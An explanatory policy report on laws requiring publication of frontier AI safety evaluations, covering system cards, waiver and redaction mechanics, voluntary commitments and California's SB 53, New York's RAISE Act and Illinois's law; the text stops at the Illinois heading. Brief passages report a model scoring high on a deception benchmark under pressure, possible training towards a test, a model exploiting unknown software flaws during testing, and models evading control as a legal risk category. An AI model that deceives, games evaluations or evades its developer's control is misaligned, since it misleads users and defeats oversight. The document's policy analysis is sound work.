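# Mandatory publication of frontier AI safety evaluations, and what waivers do to it

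## What publishing an evaluation means and what a waiver is

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws identify these companies by the computing power they use in training and sometimes also by revenue. Frontier developers run safety evaluations, which test what harm a model could do or enable, how it behaves, and how well its safeguards work. For years, each developer chose which results to make public. Laws in California, New York and Illinois now require developers to publish results or give them to an authority, as does a European Union Code of Practice for developers that sign it. All these rules also let developers withhold some information.

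Most published results appear in a system card (some developers call it a model card), which a developer releases with a model to report its evaluations and safeguards. California's SB 53 and similar state laws require a transparency report when a developer deploys a new frontier model. Signatories of the EU Code give the European AI Office a Model Report on the model's risks. All these documents build on the developer's safety framework, its written policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a risk threshold.

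### One test, from task to threshold

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes an example of a dangerous-capability test, TroubleshootingBench. OpenAI suspects that a lack of hands-on laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles to a novice making a known biological weapon, and the test measures part of that skill. Scientists with PhDs in fields such as virology and genetics wrote out 52 procedures they had used in the lab. For each one, they wrote three questions that each introduce a realistic mistake and describe the failed result. The model has to find and correct the mistake in a short answer. The procedures are not available online, so the model should not have seen the answers in training.

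Twelve other PhD experts took the same test. OpenAI uses the 80th-percentile expert's score, 36.4%, as its indicative threshold. Astra scored 48.44%.

That score comes from one of four tests that help OpenAI decide whether to rate a model "High" in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help with known severe threats. Astra passed the threshold on three of the four. OpenAI treats it as High as a precaution and applies the safeguards that come with that rating. OpenAI also says that two of the four tests may be saturated, meaning that models now score too high for the tests to tell them apart, and that it may retire those two.

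### What a reader needs in order to judge a score

Readers can learn very little from the 48.44% figure alone. For *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies, and drew up a checklist of what a reader needs. The checklist includes how testers wrote and graded the questions, which humans they compared the model with, and what result would have counted as worrying. It covers only how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test is.

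Some items on the list, such as the exact model version, are less straightforward than they look. In August 2026, two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol were in use under the same name, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* distinguishes them by month of release. Outside testers also often work on a pre-launch snapshot. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* system card of April 2026, the snapshots tested by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio differed slightly from the model customers received.

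The effort that testers make to draw out a capability, which the field calls elicitation, matters just as much. A low score may mean that the model cannot do the task or that nobody tried hard enough, and OpenAI describes its capability results as a lower bound for this reason. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives an unusually full account of one such test in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. The model had to design RNA sequences with two hours of tool use and one million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). It made eight attempts, and Anthropic compared them with the work of 57 people who had two to three hours each. Because the budget is in print, outsiders could dispute it. The reviewers in *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. (The wages and token price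 that they quote would give six to fifteen times, before counting the model's computer hardware.)

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) defines a pre-mitigation model as one with no safety measures, which refuses nothing, and a post-mitigation model as one that has had safety training or sits behind filters. A pre-mitigation evaluation estimates what someone could do after getting round the safeguards, while a post-mitigation evaluation tests the safeguards themselves. Another of OpenAI's biology tests, a set of 60 multiple-choice questions, shows how much the way refusals are counted can affect a score. Astra scored 63.33%, below the 80% threshold, but it had declined to answer many questions fully. When OpenAI counted those as correct, the score rose by 16 questions to 90.00%, above the threshold. OpenAI published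 both scores and calls the adjusted one a conservative upper bound.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that its Beam model refuses or steers away from 88.9% of harmful requests. Beam is an open-weight model, which anybody can download, and users can strip the safeguards from such models by further training. The reported refusal rate does not describe Beam with its safeguards removed.

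Readers can partly work out the uncertainty for themselves. If the 156 questions of TroubleshootingBench were independent, Astra's score of 48% would have a 95% margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, which would keep it above the 36.4% threshold. But the questions come in groups of three, each based on a shared procedure. In the extreme case where the answers in each group are either all right or all wrong, the margin grows to almost 14 points and the low end falls just under the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain, because it is the 80th percentile of only twelve experts' scores and so depends on two or three people.

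### Publication, deposit and disclosure on request

Publication makes a result available to anyone. Deposit gives it to an authority or an archive, which may or may not make it public. With disclosure on request, the holder releases a result only to people who ask for it, and may refuse them or attach conditions.

People often confuse publishing an evaluation with sharing it with a government body, partly because developers do a good deal of the latter. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers already share many details of their evaluations with national AI safety institutes. Bowen and colleagues want both, with mandatory disclosure of pre- and post-mitigation capabilities to approved government bodies and a minimum standard for what the public sees. To connect the two, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer that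 leaves sensitive details out of its public report give them to an independent third party and print that party's statement in the report. Readers would then know that an outsider had seen the withheld details, though they still could not examine those details themselves.

### Reasons to publish and reasons to withhold

The review of Mythos 5.1 is a representative example of what outside checking can do. The reviewers used only public documents and agreed with Anthropic that the model probably does not cross the company's threshold for helping well-resourced teams develop novel chemical or biological weapons. They also found that this conclusion relies on a small group of experts, including only three for chemistry, and that Anthropic had disclosed no third-party assessment of the risk.

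Publication also allows comparison between companies, but this requires their thresholds as well as their scores. OpenAI and Anthropic both use a virology test from SecureBio. OpenAI sets its threshold at 31%, roughly the score of an 80th-percentile expert, while Anthropic uses 22.1%, the average expert's score. Astra and Mythos 5.1 both score far above either threshold, but a model scoring 25% would exceed Anthropic's and not OpenAI's. Outsiders could know that only if both companies published their thresholds.

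McCaslin and colleagues argue that governments need detailed results to make policy that is neither too cautious nor too lax. They cite Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market.

There are also real reasons to withhold details. A detailed account of a weapons test can help an attacker. The prompts, tools and training methods behind a score may be trade secrets that a competitor could copy. Security can also require delaying publication. During one test, Astra found and used two previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI is still reporting to the software's maintainers. Publishing test questions can spoil the test, since later models may learn the answers in training. Some opponents of publication duties argue that these duties discourage testing.

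Some reasons for withholding information last longer than others. A software flaw needs to stay secret only until shortly after it is repaired, and a test question only until the test is no longer used, but instructions for making a pathogen do not become safe with time. A good exception would end when the reason for it ends.

### The default-with-waiver rule

Under a default-with-waiver rule, a developer must publish unless it claims an exception or an authority grants one. An exception is any rule that lets a result stay unpublished, and there are four kinds. Individual laws set their own terms, but the usual pattern looks like this:

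| Exception | Who decides | Are reasons required? | Who checks? | Does it expire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver: lifts the duty in a particular case | The developer claims it or an authority grants it | Under some rules, in writing; under others a bare claim is enough | An authority, if it approves or audits claims | Only if the rule sets an end date |
| Redaction: removes passages from a document that is otherwise public | Usually the developer | Often no more than a general ground, such as trade secrecy | Only someone who holds the full text | Rarely |
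| Delay: moves the date of publication | The developer invokes it or an authority grants it | Usually a qualifying event | Anyone who knows the due date | Yes, unless the developer can renew it |
| Scope exemption: keeps a model, company or test outside the duty | Lawmakers write the definition; the developer applies it to itself | No | Usually nobody | When the definition changes, or the model or company outgrows it |

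Substantiation is the written reasons a developer gives for claiming an exception. Preparing it takes the developer some work and gives an authority something to reject, so a rule that requires it may produce fewer claims than a rule that accepts a ticked box. Substantiation does not apply to scope exemptions, because a developer outside the definition files nothing and so makes no claim to examine.

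### Six ways a result fails to reach the public

An evaluation result can go unpublished because it is out of scope, because a waiver covers it, or because the developer never files it even though publication is required.

A published evaluation can come late, have important parts redacted, or give too little detail to be useful. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI released its Deep Research tool before publishing the system card it had promised. The GPT-5.5 system card contains only a few sentences on biological testing by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body. OpenAI reports there that the testing did not indicate a broad increase in capabilities relevant to national security, compared with a version of the older GPT-5, but gives no scores.

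The losses add up. The numbers below are invented, and describe 100 evaluation results that developers produce in one year under a default-with-waiver rule.

| Step | Results lost | Results left |
|---|---|---|
| Developers produce results | – | 100 |
| Out of scope | 20 | 80 |
| Waived | 4 | 76 |
| Never filed | 16 | 60 |
| Late | 10 | 50 |
| Redacted until the result is unusable | 10 | 40 |
| Too thin to use | 15 | 25 |

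The duty covers 80 results, and developers waive 4 of them, a waiver rate of 5%. Only 25 of the 80 are published on time and in usable detail, a publication rate of 31%. The publication rate is the product of the shares that remain after each step following scope (0.95 × 0.79 × 0.83 × 0.80 × 0.63). Waivers account for the 0.95, so they reduce the rate less than any other step. Repealing the waiver clause would add at most four usable results, and about one if the four were lost at later steps at the same rate as the other 76.

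An outsider would struggle to see any of this. Of the original hundred results, 36 leave no record, because 20 were out of scope and developers never filed the other 16. Each waiver may at least leave a claim that somebody can count.

High waiver rates can also mislead. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that developers waive 40% of the 80 results but publish all the others promptly and in full. The public then gets 48 usable results, a publication rate of 60%. That rate is almost double the one in the first case, even though there are eight times as many waivers.

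## Voluntary publication before the laws, 2023 to 2025

A publication law is worth having only if it makes companies publish more results than they otherwise would. From July 2023 to the end of 2025, American developers published their safety evaluations mostly under unenforceable promises to governments. That period is the best available baseline for judging the laws, though a rough one. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before making any such promise, so companies would probably have published some of these results without one.

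### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, accepted eight commitments negotiated by the Biden administration. In the sixth, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they agreed to publish a report for every significant new public release within scope. Each report should cover the safety evaluations, the model's significant limitations, its effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Reports should include results on dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose", and each company decides what is responsible to disclose.

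The commitments set no deadline, so a company that publishes its report a month after releasing the model still complies. They also do not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable, as PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* noted at the time.

The scope of the July 2023 commitments is unclear. They cover only models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", and give GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, most of the large models released since then are in scope. If it means the day of release, a model is in scope only if it is more powerful than every rival, and a company that always comes second never has to report. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that when eight more companies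 signed in September 2023, the White House changed the scope for them to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. This wording covers companies behind the leader, but leaves out any new model weaker than its maker's flagship.

Sixteen companies made a second set of promises at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. They included xAI, which had not signed the White House commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is an unofficial copy of the full text. In clause VII, the companies agree to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the other commitments, such as assessing risks and setting thresholds, "except insofar as doing so would increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information". The exception applies only when the harm from disclosure would be out of proportion to the benefit to society.

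Clause VII is therefore already a default-with-waiver rule, and a very loose one. The company weighs its own commercial secrets against the benefit to society. It does not have to record its reasons or tell anyone that it has used the exception, so outsiders cannot count the waivers. The exception has no end date. Companies "should still share" the withheld details with trusted actors such as their home governments, which would be a form of deposit, but only "as appropriate".

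Whether clause VII covers evaluation results is also debatable. The Seoul text repeats the heading of the White House's sixth commitment, on reporting capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses, but omits the sentence under it that lists safety evaluations and adversarial tests. Transparency about assessing risks could require companies to disclose the results of their assessments, or only to describe their process.

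The only publication promise in the Seoul text with a date was that each company would publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve published frameworks, ten of them from the original sixteen signatories. The other six signatories, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai, are not on the list.

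### Late and missing reports in 2025

Four releases in 2025 tested what these promises meant in practice.

| Release | Date | System card or model card | Gap | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February | 25 February | 23 days | The card would follow |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | 16 April | 22 days | The release was "experimental" |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April | None | – | The model was not a frontier model |
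| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | 20 August | 42 days | No clear public explanation |

OpenAI's deep research tool browses the web and writes long reports. OpenAI first sold it to subscribers on its most expensive plan. At launch, as Bowen and colleagues describe, the company gave only a risk rating of "medium". It published the system card when it opened the tool to cheaper plans, after early customers had used it for three weeks.

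Google said it would publish a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro once the model was generally available, and it published one well before that, in April. But neither the White House text nor the Seoul text has a category for experimental releases. The White House text refers to public releases, and members of the public were already using the model. In August 2025 sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was meeting them. The Seoul text sets no date for reporting on a model and appoints nobody to interpret it, so it offered no way to settle the dispute.

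OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4.1 is stronger. The company already had more capable reasoning models on the market, and if those had passed their tests, a weaker model was unlikely to add a new danger. The Seoul commitments also apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Whether the White House commitments covered GPT-4.1 depends on what "current" means in their text, because the model was better than the GPT-4 of July 2023 but was not the best model of April 2025.

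OpenAI's argument deals only with capability, but a less capable model may also have worse safeguards. A small experiment by Bowen and colleagues shows that this can happen. They had no access to pre-mitigation models, so they estimated dangerous knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, mild enough that models rarely refuse them. They then used GPT-4o to rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe, and measured how often each model complied. GPT-4o and OpenAI's newer reasoning model o1 both answered 70–75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. GPT-4o complied with about half of the unsafe requests, whereas o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with 10–15%.

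GPT-4o's figure is based on only 39 requests, so its margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way, compared with about 10 for the other three models. The gap between GPT-4o and the rest is too large for these margins to explain, but the order of the other three is uncertain. An older model, no longer at the frontier, therefore had by far the weakest safeguards of the four. A system card for GPT-4.1 would have let readers check whether its safeguards were similarly weak. In May 2025 OpenAI launched a web page that tracks its models' safety scores, but this provides much less information than a full report on a release.

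Soon after Grok 4's launch, an adviser to xAI said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but the public waited six weeks for the results.

In these explanations, Google and OpenAI argued that no report was due, or that it was not due yet. No company used the exceptions in the texts by saying that publication would help attackers or reveal trade secrets. In the terms of the previous section, the losses came from delay and from scope exemptions that companies applied to themselves. Tighter wording on confidentiality would not have prevented any of these losses.

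### xAI's limit on deception

xAI missed the Seoul deadline for frameworks as well. Its February 2025 draft consisted largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article from the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks companies' safety policies. A fuller version followed in August, six months late. It contained something unusual, a limit that outsiders could check. xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise gives as true.

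One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model with a reported score of 71.9%. xAI justified this by saying the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that coding models often act with little supervision, so the risk of losing control of one is arguably greater. Her account of the rule includes no exception for coding models, so if it is right, xAI created the exception when it needed one.

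xAI subsequently released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but she also places it just below the threshold, so it must be the rate of lying.) The score alone cannot settle whether the model had become more honest in general or whether xAI had trained it towards the test.

Outsiders could tell that the 71.9% score breached xAI's limit only because both figures were public. A company that published neither would have avoided this criticism, so a voluntary system gives companies a reason to withhold them. The discovery also changed nothing, because xAI had already released the model and no authority could act on the breach.

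Few frameworks offer anything so easy to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practices from all twelve would score 54%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, partly because thresholds often depend on words like "severe" without a measurable condition. For major steps such as pausing development, most frameworks use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", much as clause VII does.

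The governance score, which had a median of 20%, covers audits, board oversight and decision-making as well as promises about transparency, so it is a weak guide to how much a company has promised to publish. The benchmark is also demanding. It builds on an earlier proposal by one of its authors, and the companies never agreed to meet it.

A bigger limitation is that Stelling and colleagues scored what companies wrote, not what they did. Under this method, a numerical limit like xAI's helps a company's score even if the company breaks the limit a week later.

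### How much companies published

Wang and colleagues tried to measure what signatories of the White House commitments did, using documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. They split the commitments into 30 items and marked each of 16 companies yes or no on every item. All 16 reported their models' capabilities. Only five got credit for reporting safety evaluations: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The average for the public-reporting commitment as a whole was higher, at 64%, because it gives a statement of appropriate uses the same weight as a safety evaluation.

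Five out of 16 is probably too harsh a summary. The signatories include Palantir and Salesforce, which are not known for training frontier models, and Wang and colleagues complain that the White House made the same requests of companies in very different businesses. The wording was also hard to score. Two people marked each item separately and agreed on 75.6% of the items before discussing them.

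However, a company could get a yes by publishing very little. Meta has a yes for safety evaluations, and it did publish cybersecurity tests. But Bowen and colleagues, who examined such reports, found that Meta's public account of its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear testing for Llama 3.1 was one sentence, reporting that it had detected no meaningful help to malicious actors. Readers could not tell whether Meta had tested the model before or after adding safeguards. The cybersecurity tests were also unclear on this point, because the version that Meta described as having no guardrails still refused some requests.

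The same review covered seven systems in use around the start of 2025, and only o1 had detailed results from both before and after mitigation. For Claude 3 and 3.5, Anthropic reported which thresholds a "low-refusal" version had crossed, without defining the term, and gave no post-mitigation results. Google tested only the post-mitigation version of Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities, and said that refusals had become more frequent without giving a rate. Its cloud service let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 on any data they liked, which made the safeguards easy to remove and the missing pre-mitigation results more important. Alibaba published a cursory post-mitigation test for Qwen, and DeepSeek published no safety evaluation for R1.

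The evidence from Bowen and colleagues supports the claim that companies rarely publish evaluations of both the pre-mitigation and post-mitigation versions of a model. They conclude that companies rarely run both evaluations, but their evidence doesn't establish this, because a developer could run both and publish only one. They also found that outside evaluators mostly tested post-mitigation models, so those evaluators' reports did not fill the gap.

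*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest measurement. It is the third edition of a survey that scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Most cover other matters, such as training data and energy use, but one is close to this section's subject. It measures whether a company evaluated its flagship model's risks before release and published the results at release. Four of 13 companies did (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI). Google did not. Its flagship in the index was Gemini 2.5, and the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had come out three weeks late. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability evaluations, which help to sell a model.

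Even fewer companies published details. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evidence of how well their safeguards worked, and only IBM released the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat its risk evaluations.

The index is better known for its overall average, which fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. The two averages are not a reliable measure of the trend, because Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, kept only nine unchanged, and made several of the others stricter. They also added companies such as xAI, which scored 14. Six companies that appear in both years scored lower in 2025, losing between 2 points (Amazon) and 37 (Mistral), but the new indicators could account for some or all of that.

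The fall in the number of companies willing to take part is a firmer sign of decline. In 2024 the researchers asked 19 companies to submit a report on their own practices, and 14 did. In 2025 they asked 23, and seven did. Anthropic was among those that did not, so the researchers scored it from public documents. One company said its team was too busy, and another said it did not consider itself an AI developer. A change in indicators cannot directly explain this drop, though companies may have liked the new questions less. Fewer reports also mean less new information for the public. In 2024 companies used these reports to disclose new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each.

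Some of the scores reflect the effort spent gathering information as much as the company's openness. The researchers wrote the reports for the six companies that submitted none, and an AI agent they ran on the same public sources found extra information on an average of 13 indicators per company. The average score rose by almost 10 points after companies saw and disputed their draft scores. The index also gives credit for publishing an evaluation regardless of its quality. It covers only one model per company, so a missing card for another model, such as GPT-4.1, does not affect the score.

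The results for the largest American model developers are more useful for a comparison with the laws than the average over all 13 companies. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, but the new laws are mainly about models more powerful than IBM's. Of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, two published risk evaluations for their flagship models at release.

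## What California, New York and Illinois require and what developers may withhold

California was the first state to require publication. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. According to its findings, the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as sharing the same core template. Much of the wording is identical, so most of what follows about California also applies to the other two states.

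### Who must report

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training used more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as an addition or a multiplication). The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers must publish anything about their safety evaluations.

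Neither threshold measures how dangerous a model is. A well-funded laboratory with little revenue could train one of the world's most capable models and not have to publish any evaluation results. The law also does not cover a model just below the computing threshold, however weak its safeguards are.

Outsiders may not know which models are in scope, because SB 53 does not require developers to publish how much computing power they used. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, and it must consider whether anyone besides the developer could verify them. The legislature would have to pass any change.

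### What a transparency report must contain

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report gives the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. None of these is a safety evaluation, so a smaller frontier developer can comply without testing its model.

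A large frontier developer must add summaries of:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk that it carried out under its safety framework
- the results of those assessments
- how far outside evaluators were involved
- anything else it did to follow the framework for that model.

A system card that includes all this counts as the transparency report, so a company that publishes one does not need a separate document.

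"Catastrophic risk" here means only the risk that a model will contribute materially, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. Harm from information easily found elsewhere does not count. The duty therefore does not cover tests for bias or for how a chatbot treats a distressed user.

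SB 53 requires only summaries, so developers can legally publish far less than the fullest system cards contain. OpenAI published Astra's score on TroubleshootingBench, the experts' scores, the threshold and how it built the test. It could arguably have complied with one sentence saying that it had tested the model's biological capabilities and was treating the model as High. The law does not require developers to disclose scores, sample sizes or how hard testers tried to draw out a capability. It also does not require them to say whether the tested model had its safeguards on, a detail that Bowen and colleagues found missing from many reports.

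Two other provisions of SB 53 stop a summary from becoming meaningless. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a summary that mentioned three reassuring tests but omitted an alarming fourth could well be misleading. It also requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so a large developer that skips a test it promised in its framework has broken the law.

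But developers write their own frameworks. SB 53 lists ten topics a framework must cover, such as thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside evaluators, but sets no standard for any of them. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Since a vague promise is harder to break than a precise one, the law gives developers some reason to keep their frameworks vague. The frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored in 2025 were already vague, before there was any penalty for breaking them.

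### The 2025 disputes under the new rules

The disputed releases of 2025 show what SB 53 would have changed if it had been in force and the companies and models had met its thresholds.

Under SB 53, Grok 4's results, published six weeks after launch, would have been late. Google's results for Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably have been late too, because the law has no category for experimental releases. A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the primary purpose of that access is developing or evaluating the model. Google might have argued that a public experiment fits this exception, but that would be hard to defend for a product people were using in their daily work.

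The test would have been whether GPT-4.1's training used more than 10^26 operations. OpenAI's argument that it already sold more capable models would not have mattered.

Under SB 53, California's Attorney General could have sued xAI over the coding model that exceeded the limit on lying that xAI had set in its own framework. xAI would have had to show either that the limit did not cover coding models or that the company had changed the framework and published its reasons in time.

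### What a developer may leave out

Under SB 53, a result can stay unpublished in many ways. None of them is a waiver in the strict sense, because developers cannot apply to skip a report.

| Exception | Who decides | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction of a published document | The developer | Nobody routinely; the Attorney General can sue |
| A summary in place of full results | The developer | Nobody routinely; the Attorney General can sue if the summary is misleading |
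| No report for an update that is not a substantial modification | The developer, using criteria in its framework | Readers can compare the update with the criteria; the Attorney General can sue |
| No report when third parties get access mainly to develop or evaluate the model | The developer | Nobody routinely; the Attorney General can sue |
| Confidential treatment of assessments of internal use | The statute | The state's Office of Emergency Services receives a summary |
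| Good-faith defence for a false statement | The developer raises it | A court |
| Conflict with a federal contract | The developer and the federal agency, through the contract's terms | A court, if anyone brings a case |

Redaction is the exception most like a waiver. A developer may remove whatever is "necessary" to protect its trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

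Outsiders can at least count the redactions and read the developer's reasons for them, which they cannot do under the Seoul commitments. But the developer has to give reasons only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", so it can withhold part of the justification too. It needs no one's approval to redact, and it does not file the full text with the state.

The Attorney General can sue over an unnecessary redaction, but the statute gives that office no specific right to see the redacted text. The state may be most likely to learn that a redaction was unnecessary through a tip from someone inside the company. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents if they report a violation.

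Redactions also have no end date. A developer that redacts a passage about a software flaw does not have to restore it once the flaw is fixed. After five years the developer may destroy the full text, which would make the redaction permanent.

However, a developer may seldom need to redact anything, because it can omit from the summary any score it does not want to publish. It then does not have to justify the omission or keep a full text, and readers cannot see that anything is missing. The redaction clause sets conditions, but the only restriction on summaries is the ban on misleading statements. I expect much more detail to be lost through summaries than through redactions, although no one can count what summaries omit.

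SB 53 requires a developer to publish a new report for a "substantially modified" version of a model but does not define the phrase. Each large developer explains in its framework how it decides which changes qualify. Developers update their models often, sometimes without changing the name, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol. The law does not address a series of small updates that add up to a large change.

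### Models that only the developer uses

Developers also use their most capable models internally, sometimes long before release. Since no third party has access, SB 53 does not treat this as deployment and requires no transparency report. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must instead send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

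Developers send these summaries to the state, which does not have to publish them. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and only staff with a specific need to know may read them. The office must publish anonymized information about serious incidents each year, but that report does not have to cover internal-use assessments. The statute requires the office to review developers' incident reports but not these summaries, so the state could comply with the law without reading them.

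### False statements, federal contracts and penalties

The ban on false statements doesn't apply if the developer made the statement in good faith and the statement was also reasonable under the circumstances. This good-faith defence is sensible because any score a company publishes might turn out to be wrong, and without it cautious lawyers would have a reason to advise publishing less.

It also covers a common failing of safety evaluations. If testers make only a modest effort to draw out a dangerous capability, they may report a low score and sincerely believe it. The Attorney General would have to convince a court that the developer was unreasonable to rely on such a weak test, and the field has few agreed standards for judging that.

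California's SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. An agency that buys a model could therefore require the developer to keep certain tests secret, and the public might never see the contract. The New York and Illinois laws have no such clause, but they still allow developers to redact information to protect national security or comply with federal law.

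Only the Attorney General can seek penalties, and only from large developers. A smaller frontier developer that publishes no report, or a false one, breaks the law but faces no fine under it. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company in this tier. The statute does not specify whether a report that lacks all four required summaries is one violation or four.

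### What California's legislature cut

Earlier versions of SB 53 would have required much more. In *SB 53* (July 2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a version that would have required developers to publish the results of their risk assessments, with no mention of summaries. Developers would also have had to publish separate results on how well their safeguards worked, which would have covered part of the gap between pre-mitigation and post-mitigation evaluation.

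The July text also required developers to publish the results of assessments by the outside evaluators they hired, how much access those evaluators had before deployment, and any limits on what the evaluators could tell the public or the government. The final law requires only a summary of "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

The scope also shrank. The July bill applied to any developer that had trained at least one model above 10^26 operations, and required a report for each new general-purpose model the developer deployed, whatever its size. It would have covered GPT-4.1 if OpenAI had already trained one model above the threshold. A developer could have excluded weaker models from its safety protocol, but would have had to explain publicly how it chose them.

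By September the committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), listed a series of amendments made "to address opposition concerns". Among other things, these amendments:

- removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030
- took risk assessments of internally used models out of the public disclosure requirements
- dropped all models below the computing threshold
- raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million
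- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million
- added the good-faith defence
- ended whistleblower protection for contractors
- took away the Attorney General's power to update by regulation which developers the law covers.

The redaction clause is almost unchanged from the July bill, which already had the same grounds for redaction, the same duty to describe and justify redactions, and the same five-year period. Opponents instead got a weaker law by narrowing what developers had to publish.

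There were arguments for some of these cuts. Few firms could audit a frontier developer in 2025, so the committee had proposed delaying the audit requirement until 2030. The legislature justified keeping internal-use assessments secret by finding that they might contain information that could threaten public safety. That is a good reason to redact some passages, which the July bill already allowed, but a weaker reason to withhold every such assessment from the public.

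SB 53 is also narrower than SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required outside audits, given the public redacted records, and let the Attorney General request unredacted copies.

### Where New York differs

New York's RAISE Act went through a similar process after the governor had signed it. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the original in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the original article with one that closely follows California's wording. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

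The original RAISE Act bill would have let New York's Attorney General and homeland security division request a developer's unredacted safety protocol, according to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*, but the amended law has no such provision. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. Lawmakers had already dropped a requirement for outside auditors. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the bill as introduced included this requirement, and that neither New York's nor California's final law does.

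New York can add requirements by rule, a power California lacks. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services makes the rules, and it may consider additional reporting or publication requirements where these would help safety and transparency. Without waiting for the legislature, it could require developers to provide scores instead of summaries or to send it their frameworks, but the law doesn't oblige it to do either.

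Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the office, which publishes a list of those that have filed. Illinois has a similar list. The lists will show the public which companies accept that they are large frontier developers, but not which of their models exceed the computing threshold.

### Illinois's audit

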